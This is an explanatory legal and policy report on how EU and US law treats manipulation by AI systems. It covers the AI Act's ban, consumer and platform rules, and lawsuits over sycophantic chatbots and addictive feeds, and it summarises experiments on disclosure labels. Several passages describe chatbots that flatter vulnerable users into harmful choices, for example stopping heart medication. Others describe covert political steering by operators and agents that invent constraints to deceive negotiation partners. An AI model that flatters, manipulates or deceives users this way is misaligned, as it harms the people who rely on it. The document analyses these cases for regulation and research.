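In the next case, nobody gave an instruction. A chatbot trained partly on user approval tells a man that his plan to stop taking his heart medication is brave and sensible, and he stops. The European Commission discusses a similar case, a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest or water. If the provider could expect some users to follow the advice and took no adequate precautions, the system is illegal even if nobody intended this behavior. The man's case fits this pattern because he made an identifiable decision, the danger to his health is serious, and paragraph 69 covers a technique learned from feedback.

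The man may struggle to prove causation, though, because sycophancy usually follows the user's lead. If he had already made up his mind, the chatbot's praise did not cause a decision that he would not otherwise have made. The conversation would be the best evidence. His case is strong if he wavered or asked about the risks and the chatbot brushed his doubts aside, but much weaker if he announced a settled plan and the chatbot applauded it, however recklessly. The provider could also argue that the flattery was incidental and that it had taken reasonable care to prevent it.

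The last case is a video feed that maximises watch time. Over two years it moves a woman from long documentaries to short clips of people arguing, and she now prefers the clips. Here it is unclear whether the technique even counts as manipulative. The European Commission treats personalised recommendations as persuasion when they rely on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. A feed whose workings users cannot see falls somewhere between persuasion and manipulation.

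Her case also involves no single distorted decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day's feed raises the share of her viewing that goes to arguments by 0.05 percentage points. No single day's feed comes close to appreciably impairing her judgement, but after 730 days the share has risen by 36.5 points. Franklin and colleagues predicted this gap in 2023, arguing that a system might distort a person's preferences at one time and harmfully change her behaviour only much later, and that a law focused on behaviour could miss it. In their view, because preferences and behaviour influence each other, even a regulator who cared only about behaviour would have to consider preferences.

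The ban also requires significant harm. A changed taste in videos does not meet that standard, and the woman would not call it harm at all. The guidelines acknowledge that psychological harm can accumulate unnoticed, and that addictive design can lead to anxiety, depression and lost sleep. If her two years with the feed ended in compulsive use, the ban could apply. The feed's provider would then point to paragraph 96, which excludes harm from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control, and there are many such factors over two years.

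Franklin and colleagues proposed extending the ban to systems that "purposefully and materially" distort preferences. This would cover an operator who set out to change people's tastes. It would cover drift that no one intended only if "purposefully" has the functional sense they give it, in which a system can have a purpose that no human shares.

### Laws with lower thresholds

The main laws that bear on manipulation, other than the AI Act, do not depend on intent. These are the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, Article 25 of its Digital Services Act, and Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids both deceptive and unfair business practices.

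| Rule | What it protects | Proof of intent? | Proof of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Decisions of any kind | Not required | Significant harm, at least reasonably likely |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Consumers' decisions about transactions | Not required | Not required |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Free choices by users of online platforms | Not required | Not required |
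| US deception law | Reasonable consumers' choices | Not required | Not required, but the claim must be likely to matter to the choice |
| US unfairness law | Consumers generally | Not required | Substantial injury, actual or likely |

The directive on unfair practices is the law most similar to the AI Act's ban, and the European Commission uses it to interpret the phrase "material distortion". An authority does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, only that a practice was likely to affect an average consumer's decision. A trader can break the rule by presenting accurate information misleadingly. But the directive covers only commercial practices and consumers' decisions about transactions. It could apply to a chatbot that flatters people into an expensive subscription, but it would do little to protect the voter or the woman with the feed.

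Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. Its usual targets are "dark patterns", such as a cancel button that is hard to find. The European Commission regards dark patterns as a manipulative technique that the AI Act also prohibits if they are likely to cause significant harm, which implies that Article 25 covers milder cases too. But Article 25 does not apply to practices that data protection law covers, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and it is easier to apply to a misleading button than to a ranking whose effect appears only after months.

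Article 25 also applies only to online platforms, and a chatbot may not be one. In *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, published in March, Kaun (2026) complained that chatbots fell between the AI Act, which she saw as mainly regulating models, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms. The Commission was then considering whether to designate ChatGPT a very large search engine. On 31 August the EU added ChatGPT to its list of services under stricter scrutiny, the first chatbot on it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). Listed services have extra duties, such as assessing the risks they pose to society. But if ChatGPT is listed as a search engine, Article 25 does not automatically apply to it.

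In the United States, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Unfairness law could plausibly cover the flattering chatbot, since a patient who trusts it may not be able to see the danger. It fits the feed less well, because the company would answer that anyone can close the app and that most people enjoy it. Both rules apply to commerce, and a regulator who used them against a chatbot's political opinions would soon face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment.

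### Why make intent irrelevant?

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) make the fullest argument for leaving intent out. Defamation, copyright and criminal law often make liability, or its size, depend on what the person responsible meant. They argue that AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so if liability still depends on intent, people could escape it by using a program.

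Ayres and Balkin point out that courts have long had to judge people whose minds they cannot read and companies that have no single mind. Courts sometimes ascribe an intention. The law of intentional torts (deliberate wrongs against others) treats people who know that a result is substantially certain to follow from their actions as if they had wanted it. At other times courts ignore intention and compare conduct with an external standard, usually reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. They argue that the law should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and that where a human's liability would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose, the people who design and run a program should have to act reasonably.

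Responsibility always falls on people and companies, never on the program. A company that replaces an employee with an AI agent should not owe its customers less care. How this would work in private lawsuits is a separate question. For a public ban, this principle leads to a rule much like the European Commission's reading of Article 5, under which a provider is responsible for manipulation it could have foreseen and did not take reasonable steps to prevent.

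Objective standards also cover operators who disguise their intent. Suppose an operator wants its users to become more hostile to immigration. It could write that into the system prompt, where a leak would expose it, or it could train several versions of its system on different engagement metrics and keep the one that moves users that way. The company's records would then show only that it had chosen a watch-time metric. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubt that vendors would admit to an intention, and that doubt is stronger here because there may be no written record of one.

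Requiring proof of intent would give operators an incentive to influence users through a metric rather than a written instruction. Suppose the fine is €35 million and, using invented probabilities, an authority can prove intent in 60% of cases that involve a written instruction but in only 5% of those that involve a metric. The expected fine is then €21 million for the instruction and €1.75 million for the metric, although the influence on users is the same. A rule based only on effects removes this difference. It also removes a reason for managers to avoid finding out what their product does to people, since the test in the guidelines is what a provider could reasonably have foreseen.

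This argument about disguise rests on incentives, and there is little direct evidence that companies disguise their steering. In the best-documented case of likely steering, at xAI, the owner announced what he wanted and the company changed the instructions in public. Disguised steering may simply be hard to find. Companies may also have had little reason to hide it because, as the political chatbot example shows, it was probably legal anyway.

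### Persuasion, free speech and the missing baseline

If the law punishes effects, advertising, campaigning and teaching seem to be at risk, since they are meant to change what people do. The European Commission tries to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion is open about the AI system's objectives and workings, provides accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves, whereas manipulation is mostly covert and often serves the manipulator at the person's expense. Ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself, and a language course may use subliminal techniques if it is open about them and the learner freely agrees.

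These distinctions are reasonable, but they depend largely on the harm threshold. The Commission's examples of lawful systems include a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and security training that sends staff fake scam messages without their knowledge. Both are covert and distort behaviour, but they are allowed because they are unlikely to cause significant harm. If legislators removed the threshold to cover the political chatbot, they would need another way to protect these systems. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested a "reasonable person" test, like the one in Canadian privacy law, which allows organisations to use personal data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

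A more limited change would keep the harm threshold for unintended effects but drop it where an authority can prove that an operator covertly set out to change people's views. It would make little sense to require proof of harm before calling a secret political instruction manipulation.

That proposal faces a free speech objection. American courts protect speakers by requiring proof of their state of mind. A public figure who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and in *Counterman v. Colorado* the Supreme Court required prosecutors in a case about online threats to show that the speaker had some understanding that his statements were threatening. Both rules exist because people who fear a legal mistake will censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin reply that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty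 to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They answer the objection that users have a right to hear what a program generates by pointing out that courts do not excuse malicious defamation just because an audience wanted to hear it.

Their reply is convincing for drift, where nobody is trying to say anything. It is much weaker for deliberate political steering, because an operator who writes a partisan system prompt is a person with opinions, rather like a newspaper owner with an editorial line. Ayres and Balkin would mostly keep ordinary defamation rules for a person who prompts a chatbot and publishes the result. Writing a system prompt falls between designing a product and writing an article. The best ground for regulating it is that a chatbot's users may not know it has an editorial line, whereas readers know that a newspaper has one. This supports requiring disclosure more than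 it supports a ban.

The baseline problem remains even if everyone agrees on the standard. The third condition of Article 5(1)(a) compares the chance that someone makes a decision $d$ with the AI system and without it:

$$P(d \mid \text{system}) > P(d \mid \text{no system})$$

This is manageable for one decision. Researchers could give some people a flattering chatbot and others a neutral one, ask both groups about the same medical choice, and compare the results. The guidelines allow authorities to judge by an average member of the affected group or, when the manipulation is personalised, to examine specific individuals instead. Two years of drift involve thousands of small decisions, each of which changes what the system shows next and what the person wants next. Under an effect-based rule, the authority doesn't have to prove what the company intended, but it does have to work out what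 the woman with the feed would have wanted if she had spent those years without it, and it has no such version of her to compare.

### Enforcement so far

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026. There seems to be no public decision under Article 5(1)(a) yet, although a first case in one member state could easily go unnoticed elsewhere. National authorities supervise most of the bans, but the AI Office has sole responsibility for certain systems that run on general-purpose models or inside very large platforms, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The AI Office will therefore probably supervise systems such as ChatGPT and Grok.

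Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two complaints tools the office has opened, one for the public and one that lets insiders, including engineers and contractors, report anonymously. The insiders' tool matters for disguised steering, because the only evidence of a motive may come from a colleague who heard why managers preferred one metric.

The known cases have relied on laws other than bans on manipulation. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act over Grok, but it concerned sexualised images, not political influence. In May, Pennsylvania sued Character.ai, a company whose users create chatbot characters, because one of the chatbots had allegedly posed as a licensed psychiatrist and given a false licence number. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed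 Psychiatrist* says the state relied on its Medical Practice Act. Under that law, the state does not have to prove that the chatbot distorted anyone's decisions. Character.ai replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer.

Newer EU rules also tend to name a specific outcome. Two bans that apply from 2 December 2026 cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to William Fry, a provider breaks them if such material is the system's intended purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The guidelines had to read this safeguards test into Article 5(1)(a), whereas the new bans include it explicitly. The test is easier to apply to images, because an inspector can see whether a system produces them.

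The EU KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would apply the same approach to something closer to preference drift. Companion chatbots and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships where these are likely to create emotional dependencies. Zarkos (2026), in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act*, considers this new because it regulates the design of the relationship itself, and not only harmful content or time spent. An authority would have to show that dependency was likely, but would not have to prove anyone's intent or identify a distorted decision. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time.

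## Can companies be liable for influence they did not intend?

A provider can hardly test in advance for a dependency that takes months to develop, but a court can examine one after someone is hurt and sues. Thousands of Americans have sued social media companies, and a smaller number have sued chatbot makers. Most claim negligence, defective design or failure to warn, none of which requires proof that the company meant to hurt anyone.

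Liability for intended wrongs such as fraud and battery depends on what the defendant wanted, or knew would almost certainly happen. Negligence depends on whether the company took less care than a reasonable company would over a risk it could foresee. A product's design is defective under one common test if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and under another if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A company may also be liable for failing to warn of a danger, even if the design is sound.

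In 1947 an American judge, Learned Hand, put the idea behind negligence into a formula. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sycophancy test would cost a chatbot maker $500,000, and that releasing the model untested carries a 1% chance of injuries worth $100 million. Then $P \times L$ is $1 million, and skipping the test is careless. Juries do not work through this sum, but it shows why motive drops out. A manager who skipped the test out of greed and one who forgot about it face the same numbers.

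### The Los Angeles verdict

Kaley, a 20-year-old Californian whom court papers call K.G.M., brought the first social media addiction case to reach a jury. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what users post, so her lawyers based the case on the platforms' design. They argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters had made her use compulsive. She testified that she had developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

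Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) explains that the jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use of the platforms was a "substantial factor" in her problems, not whether the platforms had created them. The companies pointed to the abuse at home described in her medical records, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a cause. YouTube also argued that she had barely used its platform.

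On 25 March 2026 the jury found that Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, had been negligent in designing the two apps and had failed to warn of their dangers. It awarded the plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was made responsible for 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google for 30%, or $1.8 million, according to Reuters' *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids* (2026).

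The compensatory half of the award rests on negligence, which a plaintiff has to show only to be more likely than not. California allows punitive damages, the other half, only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so the jury must have found at least one of these. Malice can be despicable conduct by someone who knows of a danger to others and willfully disregards it, even without a wish to injure them.

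Evidence about what executives knew was therefore important. Jurors saw internal Meta documents about attracting "tweens". They also saw a memo noting that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13, as to competing apps. They heard that Meta had lifted a temporary ban on beauty filters after some of its staff warned that the filters could harm teenage girls. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that the evidence of harm had not seemed clear enough to justify limiting people's expression.

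This verdict makes sense even if nobody at Meta wanted a teenager to become depressed. People at the company wanted children to keep scrolling, were warned that this might harm them, and went ahead. Without the warning, Kaley could still have won her $3 million in compensation if a careful company would have foreseen the danger, but the case for punitive damages would have been much weaker.

### After the verdict

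On 9 June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She had repeatedly told the jurors not to consider content, and she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (CNA, *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*). Meta had also cited *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that recognised First Amendment protection for platforms' decisions about what to show. Kuhl answered that *Moody* did not deal with harm from design features (Mondaq, *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and Google had said it would too.

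No later test case in the Los Angeles series has reached a verdict. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled the next one, due for trial in August, and the plaintiff then dropped the remaining claims against Meta. The trial after that was to cover two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B. Meta settled with K.D.B. on 30 October, after jury selection had begun, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that companies that settle avoid having their executives testify and their internal documents shown in public. In the parallel federal litigation, the first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies.

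The largest settlement came in August, several days into a trial in California, when Meta agreed with 52 state and territorial attorneys general to pay up to about $18 billion and change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Of that sum, $5 billion depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. Florida rejected the deal as too small.

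Next to these sums, $6 million is trivial, but it matters because it could be repeated. In *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, Morris cites a Bloomberg count of about 9,800 pending personal injury cases against the four big social media companies. But that risk depends heavily on Kuhl's distinction between design and content, and no appeal court has yet ruled on it in her case. If an appeal court rejects the distinction, the companies will have little reason to keep settling at this price.

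### Chatbots that agreed too much

The suits against chatbot makers borrow this approach. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one of its characters and killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot was a service, which product liability does not cover, and that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot wrote. In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let the case proceed. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that she accepted product claims about defective features, such as missing age checks, as distinct from claims about the ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that its output was protected speech. The parties settled before any court ruled on whether the design was defective.

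*Raine v. OpenAI* is further from a conclusion. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began discussing suicide with it. He died in April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew because it flattered users, so the withdrawal could not have helped him. His parents say that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for suicide. They claim that OpenAI sold a defective product and failed to warn parents. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes one of their arguments, that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

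Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge joined their suit with about a dozen others for pre-trial proceedings. Five of the eight suits in the original request concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs also attack what The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls a "sycophantic design", in which a system built to please people confirms whatever a vulnerable person already believes. More suits followed in October, and no chatbot injury case seems to have reached a jury yet.

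One of these claims would test when a company can no longer say it did not foresee a harm. A woman suing as Jane Doe says that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions until he stalked her. The complaint, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), says that OpenAI's automated safety system closed his account in August 2025 over apparent plans for mass violence, and that an employee reopened it the next day. It also alleges that when Doe complained that November, the company promised action and took none. If she proves this, the argument will be mainly about what OpenAI did once it knew, rather than whether GPT-4o's designers wanted to encourage delusions.

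### What the companies say

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, had sought help from people who ignored him, and had broken the terms of service by asking about suicide. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, quotes the family's lawyer as replying that Adam used the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act". The misuse argument looks weak, since a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot to teenagers can foresee that some of them will be unhappy. The argument about his history is more serious, because a jury would have to separate the chatbot's contribution from everything else in his life.

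OpenAI has also called ChatGPT a "software based service" in the San Francisco proceedings. In October it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for criminals' use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If courts accept that a chatbot is not a product, the design-defect claims fail, although ordinary negligence claims might survive.

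The speech defence is harder to dismiss for chatbots than for feeds. Infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts contain, but a chatbot flatters people through the words it writes, so its design is hard to separate from its content. Plaintiffs can avoid this problem by challenging choices that are clearly about design, such as omitting age checks or using a reward signal that favours approval. But Section 230 probably protects chatbot makers less than social media companies, because a chatbot's answers are not posts by another user.

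### When a system's conduct counts as intentional

Negligence does not require intent, but fraud does, and punitive damages nearly do. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) ask when courts should treat an AI system's actions as intentional for purposes like these. They criticise Ayres and Balkin for starting from the premise that AI programs have no intentions, because they think legal intent has never been a description of anyone's actual state of mind. The two pairs differ little in practice, since both let courts ascribe intent and keep responsibility with people and companies, and Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI.

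They propose that courts consider five factors. The first two are how far the system chooses its own means without human direction and whether it keeps pursuing a goal when obstacles arise. The third is whether its design predictably leads people to trust it or become attached to it. The fourth is whether anyone can explain its behaviour, because demanding proof of a specific human intention makes little sense if even the designers cannot say why the system acted as it did. The last is where the company deploys it, with a lower threshold for children, healthcare and finance. The answer can differ between areas of law, so the same conduct might count as intentional in a civil suit but not in a criminal trial.

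To support this, Gervais and Nay ran two experiments. In 50 trials with successive obstacles, AI agents always kept pursuing their assigned goal, and some switched programming languages to get round a problem. In negotiations, agents used deceptive tactics such as inventing constraints. This is good evidence about agents that carry out tasks. It is much less relevant to ranking algorithms, which may only predict clicks, yet most of the worry about drift is about people's feeds.

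They go too far on engagement. If a chatbot maximises session time by exploiting people's emotional vulnerabilities, they write, the harm is "the successful execution of the design goal". That is true only if the designers knew what pursuing the goal would do to people, and the same limit applies to the similar claim in *Responsible Personalisation*.

Their discussion of recklessness in criminal law is more convincing. Recklessness requires that someone was aware of a serious risk and went ahead anyway, and companies can less plausibly claim that they were unaware as evidence accumulates about how these systems behave. Courts can also treat a deliberate refusal to find out as knowledge. In the Los Angeles case, Meta's own documents and staff warnings counted against it, so other companies might conclude that it is safer never to study what their products do to people. Treating deliberate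 ignorance as knowledge when awarding punitive damages would help reduce that incentive.

### One injured person, or millions slightly changed

Liability works best for unintended harm to an identifiable person. If the man who stopped taking his heart medication falls ill, he can sue without showing that anyone intended the harm, though proving causation is as difficult as it is under the AI Act.

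Causation is much harder to prove when the influence is small and widespread. Let $r_0$ be the rate of depression among people who do not use a feed, $r_1$ the rate among similar people who do, and $RR = r_1/r_0$ the relative risk. If the feed only adds cases and never prevents any, the share of depressed users who would have been well without it is

$$\frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

Suppose the feed raises the rate of depression from 10% to 12%. Then $RR$ is 1.2 and the share is about 17%. With 10 million users, that means 200,000 extra cases. But a plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, and the chance that the feed caused any particular user's depression is only one in six. On these figures alone, all 1.2 million depressed users would lose. Statistics alone could prove causation only if the relative risk exceeded 2. Otherwise, a plaintiff needs evidence about herself, as Kaley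 had. The European Commission proposed a presumption of causation to help people injured by AI but later withdrew the proposal.

These claims do not cover drift that causes no legally recognised injury. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings because the state's product liability law requires physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The woman whose taste moved from documentaries to arguments has no injury that a court would recognise. The suit that comes closest to alleging drift was brought by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. They say that over three months ChatGPT led their son from the Stoic philosophy of Marcus Aurelius to nihilism, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).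 But they are suing over his suicide, and would have had no case if he had lived and only his mood and reading had changed.

The same limit applies to deliberate steering. An operator who deliberately steers someone into an injury is in a worse legal position than a careless one, because proof of intent can lead to punitive damages. But a political instruction like the ones xAI gave Grok normally injures no one in particular, however many people's views it changes. It also concerns content, so a voter who sued over it could not use the distinction that defeated Meta's speech defence in Los Angeles.

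State governments can sue even when there is no individual victim to bring a claim. On 14 October eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, mainly alleging that it had falsely claimed ChatGPT was safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and build dependency. Deception claims like these can produce much larger awards than Kaley's. In March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, in part for misleading people about the safety of its platforms. But these claims depend on a gap between what a company promises and what it sells, so the states would have much less to sue over if a company had promised nothing about safety.

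## What can disclosure duties reveal?

Under deception law, a company can protect itself by promising little. Disclosure laws remove that option by making the company state that people are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content, that someone has paid for a message, or how the operator has instructed a system or set it to rank content. Legislators have concentrated on making chatbots identify themselves as machines, but in experiments that notice does very little to reduce a chatbot's influence.

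### What companies must disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video. Systems on the market before August have until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,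 according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. However, a chatbot secretly instructed to favour a political party can meet the duty to users by identifying itself as an AI, without revealing those instructions.

The EU's political advertising regulation requires advertisers to label their advertisements and name the sponsor, but it does not cover AI chatbots (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*). Many people seem to ignore similar disclosure duties elsewhere. *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026) cites a 2018 estimate that only about 10% of affiliate content on YouTube and Pinterest, which earns its maker a commission on sales, carried any disclosure.

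The main rules for feeds are Articles 27 and 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 27, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and any options users have to change those parameters. The duty does not cover search engines, and platforms need not list every parameter, according to the law firm Freshfields. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer an option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's tastes. So if ChatGPT counts as a search engine, Article 27 does not apply to it but Article 38 can. Neither article requires an operator to publish a system prompt.

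California's SB 243 of 2025, a leading US state law on companion chatbots, requires operators to give a clear notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot encouraging more use. Legislators dropped that clause, which came closer than the rest of the bill to addressing the cause of drift.

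On 10 September 2026 California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws* reports that the new law's requirements for operators start in July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the law keeps the periodic notices, but by default it also limits children to an hour of continuous use and two hours a day and turns off push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. Unlike a notice, they could reduce a child's exposure to drift even if nobody has noticed any.

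### Do notices reduce influence?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message arguing for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it.

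This design favoured persuasion. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold strong views, and the word "expert" may have offset any distrust of machines. An argument built on evidence may also be equally convincing whoever wrote it, but a photograph's persuasiveness depends on whether the event took place. In experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations.

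Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran a similar test on live conversations in July 2026, a week before Article 50 took effect. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and hide that goal. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent label based on the EU's design. The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 to 99% of participants said they had talked to an AI chatbot.

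A third group saw the same label with the chatbot's instructions quoted beneath it, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. They argued back more in their own minds and thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot, but were not significantly angrier. The estimated effect was protective on all 60 issues. However, participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. A real user might leave after reading the notice, and one who saw it every day might stop reading it.

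A more intrusive notice had a larger effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that names each manipulative tactic as it appears, highlights the words and identifies the hidden aim they may serve. Among 488 people who sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, those who saw these notices moved 78% less towards that objective. In earlier interviews with 12 people, the designers found that notices added little when the manipulation was already obvious.

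Disclosing a commercial motive has worked less well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people in the United States to choose an e-book, after secretly designating a fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored", the figure was 55.5%.

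That drop of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a slight rise. The two groups also took part in separate studies a few weeks apart. Still, the warning clearly did not protect most people. One likely reason is that the label marked only the product, not the sales talk. The chatbots often promoted a sponsored book by adding caveats to its rivals or describing them flatly, and those descriptions carried no label. A shopper may also reasonably think that a sponsored novel could still be good, whereas a voter who reads that a chatbot has been instructed to change her mind has a reason to resist.

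The experiment closest to unintended influence is by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong, and others saw this plus a statement that such behaviour harms relationships. Both warnings reduced trust in the chatbot, by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but neither had a statistically significant effect on how sure people were that they had been right or how willing they were to make amends. The estimated reductions in sureness were 0.08 and 0.09, and the data do not rule out a modest benefit.

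The researchers produced this flattery with a system prompt, but to users it would look much like the flattery that GPT-4o learned in training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy works partly by making people feel understood and cared for, which the warnings did not change. It also pushes people towards what they already want to believe, so they have no rival opinion to resist. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which disclosing AI use lowered trust, but a text that people trust less may still influence them, so this is weak evidence that a notice protects anyone's judgement.

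Some findings suggest that knowing the speaker is a machine may sometimes make it less persuasive. The literature survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites a study of 554 people in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when people thought they were talking to a human. However, the best direct test of an Article 50 notice found that any effect on persuasion was smaller than 3.7 points in either direction.

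### Drift that nobody has measured

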